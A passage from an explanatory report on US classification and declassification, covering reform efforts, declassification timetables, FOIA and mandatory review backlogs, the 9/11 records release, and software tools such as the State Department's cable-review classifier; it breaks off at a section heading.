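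The other proposals had mixed success. Clinton's 1995 order had already set a ten-year norm for new secrets and automatic declassification at 25 years, both with exemptions, and Obama kept these rules. Obama also required derivative classifiers to identify themselves and take regular training, as the commission had suggested. But his order does not require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure when they first classify something. Blanton also told Congress in 2016 that no CIA director had narrowed the protection of sources and methods.

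### Later attempts

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 left the President's rules in place. It provided for reviews by inspectors general, gave the Department of Homeland Security an officer to help share information with state and local governments, and let agencies consider accurate classification when awarding bonuses. In 2012 the declassification board gave Obama 14 more recommendations for changing the system, according to the National Coalition for History.

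The next serious attempt at a general law came in 2023, after classified documents turned up at the homes of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Mike Pence. Senators from both parties introduced the Classification Reform Act, which would have brought back a test weighing harm to national security against the public interest, but Congress did not enact the test. In 2024 another bipartisan bill, the Classification Reform for Transparency Act, proposed a task force to develop stricter standards for what officials may classify. It did not become law either, and the White House review that began in 2022 ended without a new policy.

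In September 2026 Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute again called on Congress to set classification rules by law. She wants senior leaders to pay financial penalties if their agencies habitually overclassify, and employees to receive cash awards for successfully challenging a classification. These measures would change the incentives, but penalties could make officials too quick to release real secrets, and someone independent would have to judge which classifications were wrong. The awards carry less risk because an agency would pay one only after a reviewer agreed with the employee.

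Harper also proposes a 10% "declassification tax", which two researchers at the National Security Archive, Blanton's organization, had suggested in 2011. Each agency would calculate what it spends on secrecy and put a tenth of that into declassification. Based on the spending agencies reported for fiscal 2017, this would provide about $1.8 billion a year, roughly 18 times what they spent on declassification that year.

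The tax would do less to discourage new secrets, because one more needlessly classified memo adds almost nothing to an agency's bill. It would also give agencies a reason to understate their costs, so Harper's plan includes mandatory audits and standard ways of measuring them, which the old cost reports lacked.

### Why reform stalled

Agency resistance is part of the explanation. Relyea describes how intelligence and defense officials fought an early draft of Clinton's 1995 order, and conflict over who would oversee the new system delayed the order for months. Yet a president who wanted more openness could get a lot of it without a new law. Once Clinton issued the order, agencies declassified about 400 million pages in two years, by Aftergood's count.

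The constitutional problem was a good reason to write the bill carefully, but it explains less about why the bill didn't get a vote, since the committee had left the final decision with the President. Partisanship doesn't explain much either, because Helms and Moynihan sponsored the bill together and both parties' Senate leaders supported it.

Congress often opposed openness. In 1997 majorities in both houses opposed releasing the total intelligence budget, and in 1998 Congress suspended Clinton's automatic declassification program for at least several months. The House later voted to cut the Defense Department's declassification budget from $200 million to $20 million. The Senate raised it to $50 million, which Moynihan said was barely enough to keep the program going.

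Congress has been more willing to open files on a single subject. Its 1992 law on the Kennedy assassination set up an independent review board, and by 1997 agencies had released more than three million pages. A similar law opened files on Nazi war criminals, including the CIA's file on Adolf Eichmann. Many people wanted those records, whereas few voters ask their representatives for better classification rules. That difference in demand is probably the best explanation for the stall, although no one has tested it directly. Laws of this kind can reveal a great deal about a known event, but they can't provide the first warning of a harm that is still secret.

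## How long may information stay secret under the executive orders?

Because Congress never passed a general classification law, presidents decide how long most secrets last. Obama's 2009 order requires officials to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for secrecy. Nobody can recheck every document every year, so the order also sets dates on which secrecy ends automatically.

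### The timetable

Suppose a Navy official classifies a report on a new submarine's sonar in June 2026. The report could lose its classification in 2036, 2051, 2076 or 2101, depending on what the official decides now and what other officials do later.

The official has to choose a date or event for declassification, based on how long the information will be sensitive. If he can't identify one within ten years, he normally marks the report for declassification after ten years, in June 2036.

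If he thinks ten years is too short, he may instead choose any period up to 25 years, which could keep the report secret until as late as June 2051. A later official can also extend a ten-year date up to that limit if the information still meets the standard. Records of permanent historical value that are still classified are automatically declassified on December 31 of the year they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. For the sonar report, that is December 31, 2051. If the government decides that a record has no permanent value, it can stay secret until the agency destroys it, so the public may never see it.

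The Navy needs an exemption to keep the report secret until 2076. At least a year before the 2051 deadline, it must tell ISOO's director which information it wants to protect, why, and until what date or event. The government's appeals panel, ISCAP, can refuse the exemption or shorten it, and the Navy can appeal to the President.

The Navy also has to meet a stricter test than the official did in 2026. It must show that release would "clearly and demonstrably be expected to" cause one of nine harms. These include exposing a human source or a working intelligence method, helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, weakening American codes, and impairing the use of state-of-the-art technology in a weapon. The others are revealing current war plans, seriously harming foreign relations, impairing the protection of the President, revealing current emergency plans or vulnerabilities, and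 violating a law or treaty that forbids release. The Navy might meet this test if the submarine is still in service. Nothing on the list covers accidents or illegal programs as such, but a record of an accident may contain technical details that qualify.

An agency can also exempt a whole file series if its contents "almost invariably" fall under one of the nine exemptions. The exemption can usually last at most 50 years. It can keep a harmless report closed because of the other documents in the series.

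Agencies can also write approved exemptions into their classification guides if the information is still in active use. A new document can then carry a declassification date more than 25 years after it is written. *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025) gives agencies binding instructions on this.

Secrecy until 2101 is harder to justify. At 50 years, the order exempts only information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Sonar information fits neither category, so the Navy would have to propose a further exemption as an "extraordinary" case. The panel could extend secrecy past 2101 by approving another exemption at 75 years. The order bans indefinite classification, a principle that the White House's *21st Century Government* presented as new. But after 75 years the order sets no maximum and only requires the agency to name another date or event.

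These dates apply to documents, so the same fact can have several dates. A writer who uses a classification guide in 2040 may mark a new document secret until 2065, even if it repeats a fact from the 2026 report.

Restricted Data, which is information about nuclear weapons, has no expiry date. It stays secret until officials decide it is safe to release, because a president can't use an executive order to put a time limit on secrecy that a statute requires. If the sonar report also described the design of a nuclear warhead on board, the paragraphs about the warhead could stay secret after every deadline in the order had passed.

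### Missed deadlines

Clinton's 1995 order created automatic declassification and gave agencies five years to deal with records that were already more than 25 years old. The agencies were not ready in time. Clinton amended the order in November 1999, a year after Congress suspended the program, and put off the last deadlines until 2003. In March 2003, George W. Bush moved the deadline to December 31, 2006, in the White House's *Further Amendment to Executive Order 12958* (2003). A report from 1950 that should have opened in 2000 could therefore stay closed for more than six years longer without anyone deciding that it still needed protection.

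*Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) found that under the program, agencies were finally reviewing records that had sat in vaults for years and were declassifying a fairly large percentage of them. But they had exempted many high-level documents.

ISOO was later stricter about the deadline. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several agencies asked for more time because they couldn't finish reviewing their records by the end of 2020. Bradley (2020), in *Automatic Declassification Deadlines and Declassification Review Requirements*, answered that the order did not allow it. He advised agencies to review their most sensitive records first, because their own information in any records left unreviewed would lose its classification on December 31.

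The order allows some delays. Records in a single file block can stay classified until the newest one is 25 years old. Agencies can get up to five more years for media that are difficult or costly to review, and up to three for records they overlooked.

Other waivers have reduced the work without moving the deadline. Reviewers normally have to send a record to every other agency whose information it contains, a step called referral. *ISOO Notice 2021-02* (2021) directed reviewers to stop sending National Security Council staff many White House records from before January 20, 2009. *ISOO Notice 2026-03* (2026) still requires State Department referrals for information that could seriously harm foreign relations or that a treaty may protect.

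These changes have not solved the problem. In its *2021 Annual Report to The President* (2022), ISOO concluded that automatic declassification could not meet its requirements even for existing paper records. It recommended overhauling or eliminating the system. But eliminating the deadline without replacing it would make the problem worse, because an agency could then keep all its classified records secret by doing nothing.

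### Why a declassified record may still be closed

A record may still be unavailable to the public after it reaches its declassification date. The National Archives must first process it for release, as the National Security Archive explains. Before an agency hands over its records, it has to check them for its own secrets and those of other agencies, even if the 25-year deadline has passed. The National Archives won't accept the records until the agency has completed a checklist and flagged every record that needs referral.

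Referral to other agencies can add years because automatic declassification covers only the information of the agency that created the record. If a Navy report quotes a CIA source, the CIA has to review that passage separately. Once the National Declassification Center refers the passage, the CIA has a year to decide, or its information is declassified automatically. But the center sets the schedule for referrals, so that year may not start for a long time.

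Declassifying a record also removes only one reason for withholding it. Others, such as privacy law or a promise of confidentiality, may still apply. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 11 attacks, promised New York City that its interviews with first responders would stay confidential for at least 25 years, according to the National Archives' *9/11 Commission FAQs*.

An agency can classify information again after its declassification date has passed. It can do this even after someone requests the information, if the government has never officially released it. The information must still meet the usual standard for classification, and a senior official must take part in the decision on each document. For information the government has already released, the agency head must approve the change in writing, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing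 undue attention to it.

### The September 11 records

Government records made in 2001 reach their 25-year deadline on December 31, 2026, so the ones about the September 11 attacks are a current test of the rule. Agencies that wanted new exemptions should have proposed them by the end of 2025.

The Public Interest Declassification Board had campaigned for years for the declassification of two sets of records that the 9/11 Commission produced. One is a summary of presidents' briefings on al-Qaeda from the three years before the attacks. The other contains more than 1,000 pages of interviews with Bill Clinton, Al Gore and senior officials, according to the board's *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) explains that the board chose the summary over the briefings themselves because reviewing every briefing would have taken much more work.

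In 2021 the board wrote to President Biden about the records, and he ordered a review of documents on the attacks. In 2022 the appeals panel released a redacted interview with George W. Bush and Dick Cheney, and the board appealed to the panel for the summary. Agencies were still reviewing the summary in February 2026. By then the board was also calling for a government-wide review of all remaining September 11 records, with enforceable timelines (*PIDB Calls for the Review and Release of All 9/11 Records*, 2026).

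On June 30, 2026, the board wrote to President Trump. The National Security Council then directed the appeals panel to review both sets. On September 11, the government released the summary and interviews with five officials, including Condoleezza Rice and the former CIA director George Tenet. The board had also asked for the Clinton and Gore interviews, but its *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) does not list them among the day's releases.

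The 25-year rule did not force this release. The commission existed only in 2003 and 2004, according to the National Archives' *9/11 Commission Records*, so its documents would not be 25 years old until 2028 or 2029. The summary is a presidential record, which the rule covers. The interviews are legislative records, because Congress set up the commission in the legislative branch. FOIA does not apply to them, and the 25-year rule may not either, because the order was written for the executive branch.

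Agencies had left the summary unfinished for years, but the final stage took only about ten weeks from the board's letter. They may have already done much of the work, but the speed suggests that low priority had delayed the release more than the difficulty of the review had.

On the same day, the CIA released 71 items from the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence report presidents receive each day. They date from February 1998 to September 12, 2001, according to *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (Kinnard, 2026). In one from September 1998, a briefer wrote that al-Qaeda "may fly an explosive-packed airplane into a US city." Records from 1998 normally reach their deadline at the end of 2023, so the CIA had probably exempted the 1998 items or kept them in a file block with newer records.

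Many other records are still closed. The National Archives holds about 570 cubic feet of the commission's paper records, and a large percentage are classified. It can't declassify them itself and warns requesters that the review may take several years. Two days after the September release, Trump said he would look into requests from victims' families for records on Saudi Arabia's alleged role, according to ABC News' *Trump says he'll consider releasing 9/11 records after families' request* (2026).

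### Declassification at will

Presidents don't have to wait for any of these dates. The classification system rests on their own authority, so they can declassify information without following the procedures they set for everyone else. Their power to declassify nuclear secrets is less settled because Congress protected those secrets by law.

Other officials have narrower powers. Obama's order gives an agency head discretion to release information that still qualifies as secret in exceptional cases where the public interest outweighs the damage. The director of national intelligence can declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities from any intelligence agency after consulting the head of the agency that produced it.

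On July 1, 2026, Trump gave a much broader permission, saying that Bill Pulte, then the acting director, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. Pulte also ran the federal housing finance regulator and had no national security experience, according to Reuters' *Trump urges acting spy chief to declassify records, including on 2020 election* (2026). Trump expected him to stay for only a month or two.

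The permission covered records on the 2020 election, which Trump falsely says he lost through fraud. NBC News reported that a White House task force was already gathering such records to declassify some of them. A White House official said Trump wanted to share as much information with the public as possible. According to The Washington Post, House Democrats warned Pulte not to declassify election records selectively, fearing the White House would use the records to support debunked conspiracy theories.

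Any president can use the power to declassify important records without years of review to release the documents that help him and keep the rest secret. Someone who reads a newly released intelligence report on the 2020 election, for example, can't tell whether the agencies also wrote one that contradicts it. A fixed deadline is less open to this abuse because it applies to every record of the same age, although agencies can still seek exemptions.

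## How much faster are freedom-of-information and declassification requests?

Anyone can request a classified record before its declassification date in two ways. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request federal agencies' records and sue if an agency withholds them. Mandatory declassification review (MDR), a procedure under Obama's order, lets them ask an agency to review a particular classified record for release. Either can open a record years before the 25-year rule would. But at some intelligence agencies a request often takes several years, a final appeal can take more than ten, and officials may still refuse if they think the information needs protection.

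### Making a FOIA request

In the invented case of the fuel leak at the missile range, suppose a resident of the nearby town hears a rumor in 2014 and asks the Air Force for all records of fuel leaks at the range in 2012. She doesn't have to give a reason, but she has to describe the records well enough for someone to find them. The Air Force has 20 working days to decide whether to release them, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances, such as when it must consult another agency.

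Reviewers black out anything that falls under one of the law's nine exemptions and release what they can reasonably separate from it. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as Restricted Data about nuclear weapons. Exemption 5 covers legal advice and internal deliberation, so the Air Force could use it to withhold a lawyer's memo on whether to warn the town. Agencies can't withhold a record as internal deliberation if it was at least 25 years old when requested.

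One Exemption 3 statute lets the NSA withhold information about its functions whether or not it is classified. The Department of War (Defense Department) *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* shows that the NSA cited that statute 1,005 times, compared with 740 times for Exemption 1. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also proposed a law that would let the defense secretary withhold some unclassified records.

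If the Air Force refuses, the resident has at least 90 days to appeal to a more senior official, who has another 20 working days to rule. If she loses, she can sue in federal court. She can also sue without appealing if the Air Force misses its first deadline. A lawsuit can speed up her request, because a judge can order the agency to meet a schedule, but most people can't afford one.

### Secret answers and cautious judges

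Sometimes an agency will neither confirm nor deny that it has the requested records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the agency refused to say whether it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court required the CIA to justify that answer publicly in as much detail as it could.

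A Glomar response can be reasonable. If the NSA told most people who asked that it had no file on them, a foreign spy who got a different answer would know that the agency was watching him. To overcome one, a requester usually has to show that the government has officially acknowledged the information, and an accurate newspaper story isn't enough. If the missile program itself were secret, the local paper's 2019 article about the leak wouldn't force the Air Force to say whether it had records, but the Air Force's own admission in 2024 might.

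Judges rarely overrule an agency that claims information is classified. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that FOIA didn't let judges review whether a document was properly classified. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, so judges may now read the document in private and decide whether the classification is proper. But they usually accept an official's sworn statement if it is plausible, reasonably specific and not contradicted by other evidence. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court also gave the CIA wide discretion over what counts as an intelligence source.

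This caution is understandable, since a judge may not know which details would help an enemy. But it leaves the requester in a weak position, because she has to dispute the agency's account of a document she has never seen.

### Asking for a declassification review

The resident could request a mandatory declassification review instead. She would have to identify the document precisely enough for the Air Force to find it with reasonable effort. The Air Force would then have to release whatever no longer met the standard for classification, unless another law protected it.

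If the Air Force refused, she could appeal within the agency and then to ISCAP, the government's appeals panel. Under the rules in the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), she could also go straight to the panel if the Air Force didn't answer her request within a year or her appeal within 180 days. A majority of the panel members present can reverse an agency's decision. The agency head then has 60 days to ask the President to overrule the panel, and the information stays classified in the meantime, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

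She couldn't sue over the panel's decision, but the panel's members handle national security secrets in their own jobs, so they have less reason than a judge to defer to the agency.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers both classified and unclassified agency records, and one request can cover a whole subject. Mandatory declassification review (MDR) covers only classified information, but it applies to the papers that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson donated to the government, which FOIA doesn't cover. This helps explain why historians use MDR. MDR doesn't cover the current president's White House records, and the panel that hears MDR appeals can't declassify Restricted Data.

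An agency can decline an MDR request if the information is the subject of a pending lawsuit. If the agency has reviewed the information within the past two years, it can give the requester the earlier decision instead of doing a new review, and she can appeal that decision.

Neither procedure normally covers the "operational files" in which the CIA and some other intelligence agencies record how they collect intelligence. Congress exempted these files from FOIA searches, and Obama's order excludes them from MDR too. The CIA must still search them for records on the specific subject of certain official investigations into illegal or improper intelligence activity, but this exception applies only after investigators have learned of the activity.

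Requesters have to know roughly what to ask for, whatever kind of record they want. The resident can base a FOIA request on a rumor. For an MDR, she would also need to know that someone wrote a report on the missile in March 2012, and public catalogs don't list Secret reports. Historians have an easier time because when archivists remove a classified document from an open file, they leave a sheet in its place that usually gives its date and often its title. FOIA produced a key document on the 1961 Goldsboro nuclear bomb accident, and ISCAP released a review of the 1983 Able Archer war scare, but in both cases researchers already knew about the event.

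### How long FOIA requests take

At the end of fiscal 2025, agencies had 339,671 FOIA requests past the legal deadline, 27% more than a year earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). They received a record 1.7 million new requests that year. Few of these requests concerned classified information. The Department of Homeland Security, which holds immigration files, had half the backlog, and Exemption 1, which covers classified information, made up only 0.21% of the exemptions agencies cited.

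The Department of War gives separate figures for each of its agencies and commands, including several that handle a lot of classified material. It sorts requests into simple and complex ones, and requests for classified records are likely to count as complex. These are the times for complex requests that it finished in fiscal 2025:

| Office | Median, working days | Average, working days | Oldest request still open |
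|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command (Middle East) | 1,128 | 1,160 | December 2016 |
| NSA | 927 | 998 | May 2011 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 466 | 722 | October 2009 |
| Secretary's office and Joint Staff | 121 | 516 | February 2009 |
| National Reconnaissance Office (spy satellites) | 63 | 140 | September 2017 |
| Army | 21 | 88 | February 2017 |
| Navy | 20 | 86 | March 2015 |
| Whole department | 27.5 | 262 | February 2009 |

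A year has about 250 working days, so the NSA took about four years on average and the Defense Intelligence Agency nearly three. The department's median is much lower because many of its complex requests go to offices that deal with supplies or background checks. The department's average has risen since fiscal 2024, when it was 199.7 days, according to FOIA Advisor's *FOIA News*.

Some requesters give up, and others wait for years and get nothing. Requesters withdrew 442 (37%) of the 1,188 requests that Central Command closed in fiscal 2025, compared with about 5% across the Defense Department. When the NSA decided requests on their merits, it released everything in 29 cases, released part in 333, and refused completely in 720. That is a complete refusal rate of 67%, compared with 6% government-wide. Some of the NSA's refusals probably went to people who had asked whether it kept a file on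 them.

FOIA has a fast track for urgent requests, including those where delay could put someone's life or safety at risk. The NSA granted one of the 40 fast-track requests it ruled on in fiscal 2025. The CIA turned down 105 of 106 in fiscal 2024, according to Blutstein (2025) in *FOIA News*. Some requesters surely exaggerate the urgency, but in fiscal 2025 the NSA also had ten open requests that it had already agreed to speed up, and these had been waiting an average of 1,274 working days, or about five years.

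CIA delays were also getting worse. In fiscal 2024, the agency's backlog rose from 2,844 requests to 4,879, and the agency took an average of 838 days to decide an appeal.

Staff losses explain some of the recent growth in backlogs. FOIA staff at 25 large agencies fell by 16% in fiscal 2025, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from OGIS, the office that mediates FOIA disputes. The State Department lost 26% of its FOIA staff, and its backlog grew by 28%, to 27,619 requests.

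The Pentagon lost only about 1% of its FOIA staff, yet its reported backlog grew by 42%, from 21,436 requests to 30,476. Nearly all of the increase came from the Army, whose figure looks wrong. The Army counted all 11,474 of its open requests as overdue, although half of the simple ones had been open for nine working days or less. The NSA's backlog barely changed, rising from 2,255 to 2,292, so the latest cuts are not the main cause of its long delays.

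The Justice Department published its summary for fiscal 2025 in July 2026, so a full set of figures for fiscal 2026 probably won't appear until 2027. Adam Marshall, who litigates FOIA requests for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* that many reporters no longer use the law for any project with a deadline shorter than a book's.

### How referral multiplies the delay

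Referral slows FOIA requests as well as automatic declassification. When a requested record contains other agencies' information, the agency that received the request can consult them and then reply itself, or it can refer the record to another agency to answer directly.

Suppose a report contains information from the Air Force, the CIA and the State Department, and each has an even chance of finishing its review within a year. If they work independently and at the same time, the chance that all three finish within the year is one in eight. If they work one after another, their delays add up. Each agency also has its own requesters waiting, so it has little reason to put another agency's requesters first.

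An agency that wants to answer a request may have to wait years for another agency to review a few paragraphs. At the end of fiscal 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency had 218 unanswered consultations from other agencies, the oldest from April 2018. The NSA had 149, the oldest from January 2018. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had been holding one since September 2015.

Some referrals are unnecessary. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (2026) issued a list of the agencies that may receive referrals when records become 25, 50 or 75 years old. The list should save reviewers from sending old records to agencies with no exemption to claim, but it applies to automatic declassification and does not directly speed up a FOIA request about a recent event.

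### The queue at the appeals panel

Mandatory declassification review (MDR) is no quicker. Agencies rarely answer an MDR request within a year, according to the legal research site LLRX, so most requesters can appeal directly to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones, the Information Security Oversight Office reported. About 1,200 were still pending.

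At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need about 86 years to decide all the pending appeals, but the queue should empty sooner because some appeals will close without a decision. That year, the panel decided 14 appeals, another 44 closed without a decision, and 34 new ones arrived, so the queue shrank by 24. At that rate, it would take 50 years to empty. If the panel took cases in order and 58 appeals left the queue each year, a person who filed a new appeal would wait about 21 years.

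The panel doesn't take cases in order. It weighs several factors in choosing which to hear, so nobody can predict how long a particular appeal will take. Its fiscal 2024 decisions included appeals with case numbers from 2014 and 2015, which had waited about ten years. In March 2026 the panel released documents from appeals with case numbers from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2019, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (2026). That August it released 38 documents from an FBI official's files, in an appeal with a 2008 case number.

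The 2019 appeal concerned Project Greek Island, the bunker built for Congress under a West Virginia hotel. The Washington Post had revealed the bunker in 1992, but the panel still kept part of the document secret.

In fiscal 2024 the panel ruled on about a tenth as many documents as in fiscal 2017. The pandemic slowed it by closing the secure rooms where people read classified files. Agencies also delay it by failing to send records. LLRX counted 400 appeals in which the panel was waiting for records, including 290 appeals from before 2018.

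More than half of the appeals reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Under the August 2026 rules, the panel can vote to send such a case back to the agency. An agency that failed to answer a request within a year gets another year, and one that failed to answer an appeal within 180 days gets another 180. This could clear many cases that don't need review by senior officials. But the notice sets no penalty for an agency that misses the second deadline, so some requesters may just wait longer.

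The rules on precedent look more promising. Agencies had often applied a panel decision only to the document in question, so people had to appeal again over the same kind of information. The new notice requires agencies to change their classification guides to match the panel's decisions and to apply those decisions in later reviews, so one ruling could settle many appeals if agencies comply.

### What comes out, and who asks for it

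When ISCAP does decide, it usually releases something. In fiscal 2024 it upheld the agency completely on only seven of 33 documents. Agencies also released most of what they reviewed at the first stage of MDRs in fiscal 2003, with 71% of pages released in full and another 26% in part, according to figures in the oversight office's *2003 annual report*. Requesters filed 5,354 new requests that year and only 43 appeals. The 2003 figures are old, and people tend to request documents they expect to get, but the figures suggest that agencies often release a record once someone reviews it.

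Very few people use the final appeal. Three researchers filed 820 of the 1,195 appeals that LLRX found pending in 2024: Allan Johnson, a retired Air Force officer (424); William Burr of the National Security Archive (269); and the historian Peter Pesavento (127). Most of the other appellants were also historians, authors or academics, who, unlike most reporters, can wait for years.

LLRX asks whether one person should be able to file hundreds of appeals, but notes that researchers could reasonably object to a limit when each appeal may take a decade. A limit would shorten the appeals queue without making agencies answer the original requests sooner.

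## Why is the backlog of digital records growing, and can software clear it?

Nearly every way of releasing a secret record, whether by deadline or on request, involves a person reading it first. With paper, this was slow but workable. A reviewer opened a box, learned from the folder labels what the files were about, and read the pages in order. The National Archives counts a cubic foot of paper as 2,500 pages, as David notes, so a manager could estimate the work by looking at a shelf.

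Digital records don't fit this method. Forty people may have copies of one email, each with different replies and attachments. A chat message that reads "yes, go ahead" means little without the messages around it. A satellite image has no words to search, and a database has no pages. There are also far more digital records, because they are so easy to write and copy. Before the National Declassification Center existed, the Public Interest Declassification Board called classified electronic records a "truly monumental problem looming on the horizon", in a report quoted by Fox News (2015).

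### How much is waiting

The Clinton presidential library holds about 4 terabytes of digital records, the George W. Bush library 80 and the Obama library 250. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the State Department's review of old records, gave these figures in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). His reviewers could handle at most eight million pages a year, or just over one terabyte. At that pace, the Obama library alone would take about two centuries. The real job is smaller, because much of the material probably doesn't need State's review, and photographs and video take up a lot of space. But intelligence agencies produce much more than a presidential library. The declassification board's 2012 report to Obama cited one agency that was creating about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months, four times what the Obama library holds.

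The National Archives took in 463 terabytes of classified and unclassified electronic records in 2024, according to RPAC, a group that lobbies for genealogists. The Archives' staff has since fallen from 2,891 to 2,405.

The backlog at the National Declassification Center is harder to measure. In its first 18 months, the center finished less than 5% of a 400-million-page backlog, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. By mid-2013, six months before Obama's deadline, it had assessed the whole backlog, by then put at 357 million pages, but had fully processed only 118 million pages, according to *New From NARA* (Price, 2013).

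Recent figures are incomplete. The National Archives' *NDC Release Lists* (2026) shows that 137 "entries" completed the declassification process between April and June 2026, but an entry can be a single film or a long series of files. According to Casepoint, a software vendor, the National Declassification Center released close to 1.5 million pages in the first three quarters of 2025. The Archives holds more than 300,000 cubic feet of classified records (Society of American Archivists, 2026), or about 750 million pages. Some of those pages are not yet due for release, but the center would have to work many times faster to finish the rest within a lifetime. Under the National Archives' *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan*, the agency will choose a way to measure access to restricted records in 2026, set a baseline in 2027, and then aim for increases of only 1%.

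### Too few reviewers

The Information Security Oversight Office found that agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working mainly on declassification in fiscal 2024. Of these, 539 worked on FOIA requests, 390 on automatic declassification and 97 on mandatory declassification reviews.

Agencies reviewed more than 83 million pages in fiscal 2017, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies with classified data seek automation to get ahead of digital records*. If 390 people did that work, each would have to review about 850 pages every working day, or one every 34 seconds. The 2017 workforce may have been larger, but the pace helps explain why reviewers so often pass or fail a whole document instead of removing the secret parts.

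A backlog grows each year by the number of records that arrive minus the number that people can review. In 2023, the State Department had to review about 120,000 diplomatic cables from 1998, and Charlston expects the yearly load to exceed 650,000 by 2030. If reviewers could just finish the 120,000 in 2023, and their capacity stayed the same while the load rose by equal amounts each year to 650,000 in 2030, they would be about 76,000 cables behind by the end of 2024. They would fall behind by another 151,000 in 2025.

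State has reported that software saves 60% of the labor, counting the data scientists' time, and later that it saves 80% of the reviewers' time. The same staff could then review two and a half or five times as many cables:

| Labor saved | Cables reviewed per year | Backlog at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 | 2.1 million |
| 60% | 300,000 | 1.0 million |
| 80% | 600,000 | 50,000 |

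Even with the largest saving, reviewers start to fall behind in 2030, and they have no time left to review email. The department could hire more people or improve the software, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. But it shows that software has to keep getting better just to stop the backlog from growing.

### The State Department's cables

The State Department has published the most detailed results of any agency. In October 2022 it began training a program on reviewers' past decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. The program scores each new cable from 0 to 1, with higher scores for cables that look more like the ones reviewers withheld. A score below 0.1 means "declassify", a score above 0.9 means "keep secret", and people read the cables in between.

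Cables suit this method because they are all text in a consistent format and because the department had years of labeled examples. In a test on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the program matched reviewers' decisions about 96% of the time and cut their reading by up to 63%, an official told Government Executive (2023). The pilot cost about $400,000, according to Federal News Network.

In 2023 the department ran the program on 121,536 cables from 1998. After 20 minutes of computing, it had marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for continued secrecy, and left 47,218 undecided. Reviewers checked some of the results and data scientists retrained the program, which reduced the undecided share from 39% to 8%. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, report how often reviewers agreed with it before and after the retraining:

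| Program's decision | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 99.9% of 1,587 cables | 99.5% of 2,037 cables |
| Keep secret | 86.9% of 1,427 cables | 58.1% of 405 cables |

The team blamed the 58.1% on reviewers who had misread the guidance. If so, the software had exposed a human mistake.

The figures above 99% are less impressive than they look. State found nothing of its own to protect in about 98% of the 1998 cables, so a program that cleared every cable would have been right about 98% of the time. A better measure would be the share of real secrets that the actual program missed, but State doesn't seem to have published it.

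State accepted the program's decision to clear about 97,000 cables. If reviewers would have disagreed with 0.1% to 0.5% of those decisions, the program cleared roughly 100 to 500 cables that a person would have withheld. State withheld about 2,400, so the program missed roughly 4% to 17% of the cables that reviewers would have kept secret. This estimate is rough because it rests on only about a dozen disagreements, and some of the missed cables may have been harmless.

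By June 2024 the program had reviewed 450,000 cables and the US Department of State was adapting it to other kinds of files, according to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People still check every cable that the program marks "keep secret" and a sample of those it clears. The program makes review faster, but it doesn't change the 25-year deadline. In 2023 the program was reviewing cables from 1998, so anything they revealed about a hidden harm was already 25 years old.

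### Tools at other agencies

The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), at the University of Maryland, is developing tools for the Defense Department. Its design gives each exemption rule a separate model, so engineers can correct one rule without replacing the rest. ARLIS (2024) argued against a single "black box" model because nobody could see why it flagged a passage. In one demonstration on unclassified text, a rule highlighted references to Agent Orange or napalm, and the reviewer could see which rule had highlighted them.

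ARLIS expects software to handle simple exemptions that depend on keywords, but thinks others will always need a person. The software needs models trained on another agency's data to find that agency's secrets, so agencies would still have to cooperate on referrals. By May 2025 ARLIS was testing models on real data, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board. The CIA demonstrated several tools of its own to the board that July. Neither ARLIS nor the CIA appears to have published error rates.

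The Air Force has the most ambitious project. It first built Battering Ram, which converts classification guides and policy guidance into machine-readable form and detects inconsistencies between the two, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025). The Air Force's newer Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) is a set of AI tools for classifying information and managing it afterwards.

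In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of ACME within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. That phrase could describe a database of officials' decisions or software that makes some of the decisions. The Pentagon didn't immediately say which AI models it would use.

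An Air Force notice from August put the department's backlog of paper records alone at roughly 140 million pages. In November, the Public Interest Declassification Board discussed a briefing on ACME, but its *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (2026) gives no results.

### Two kinds of error

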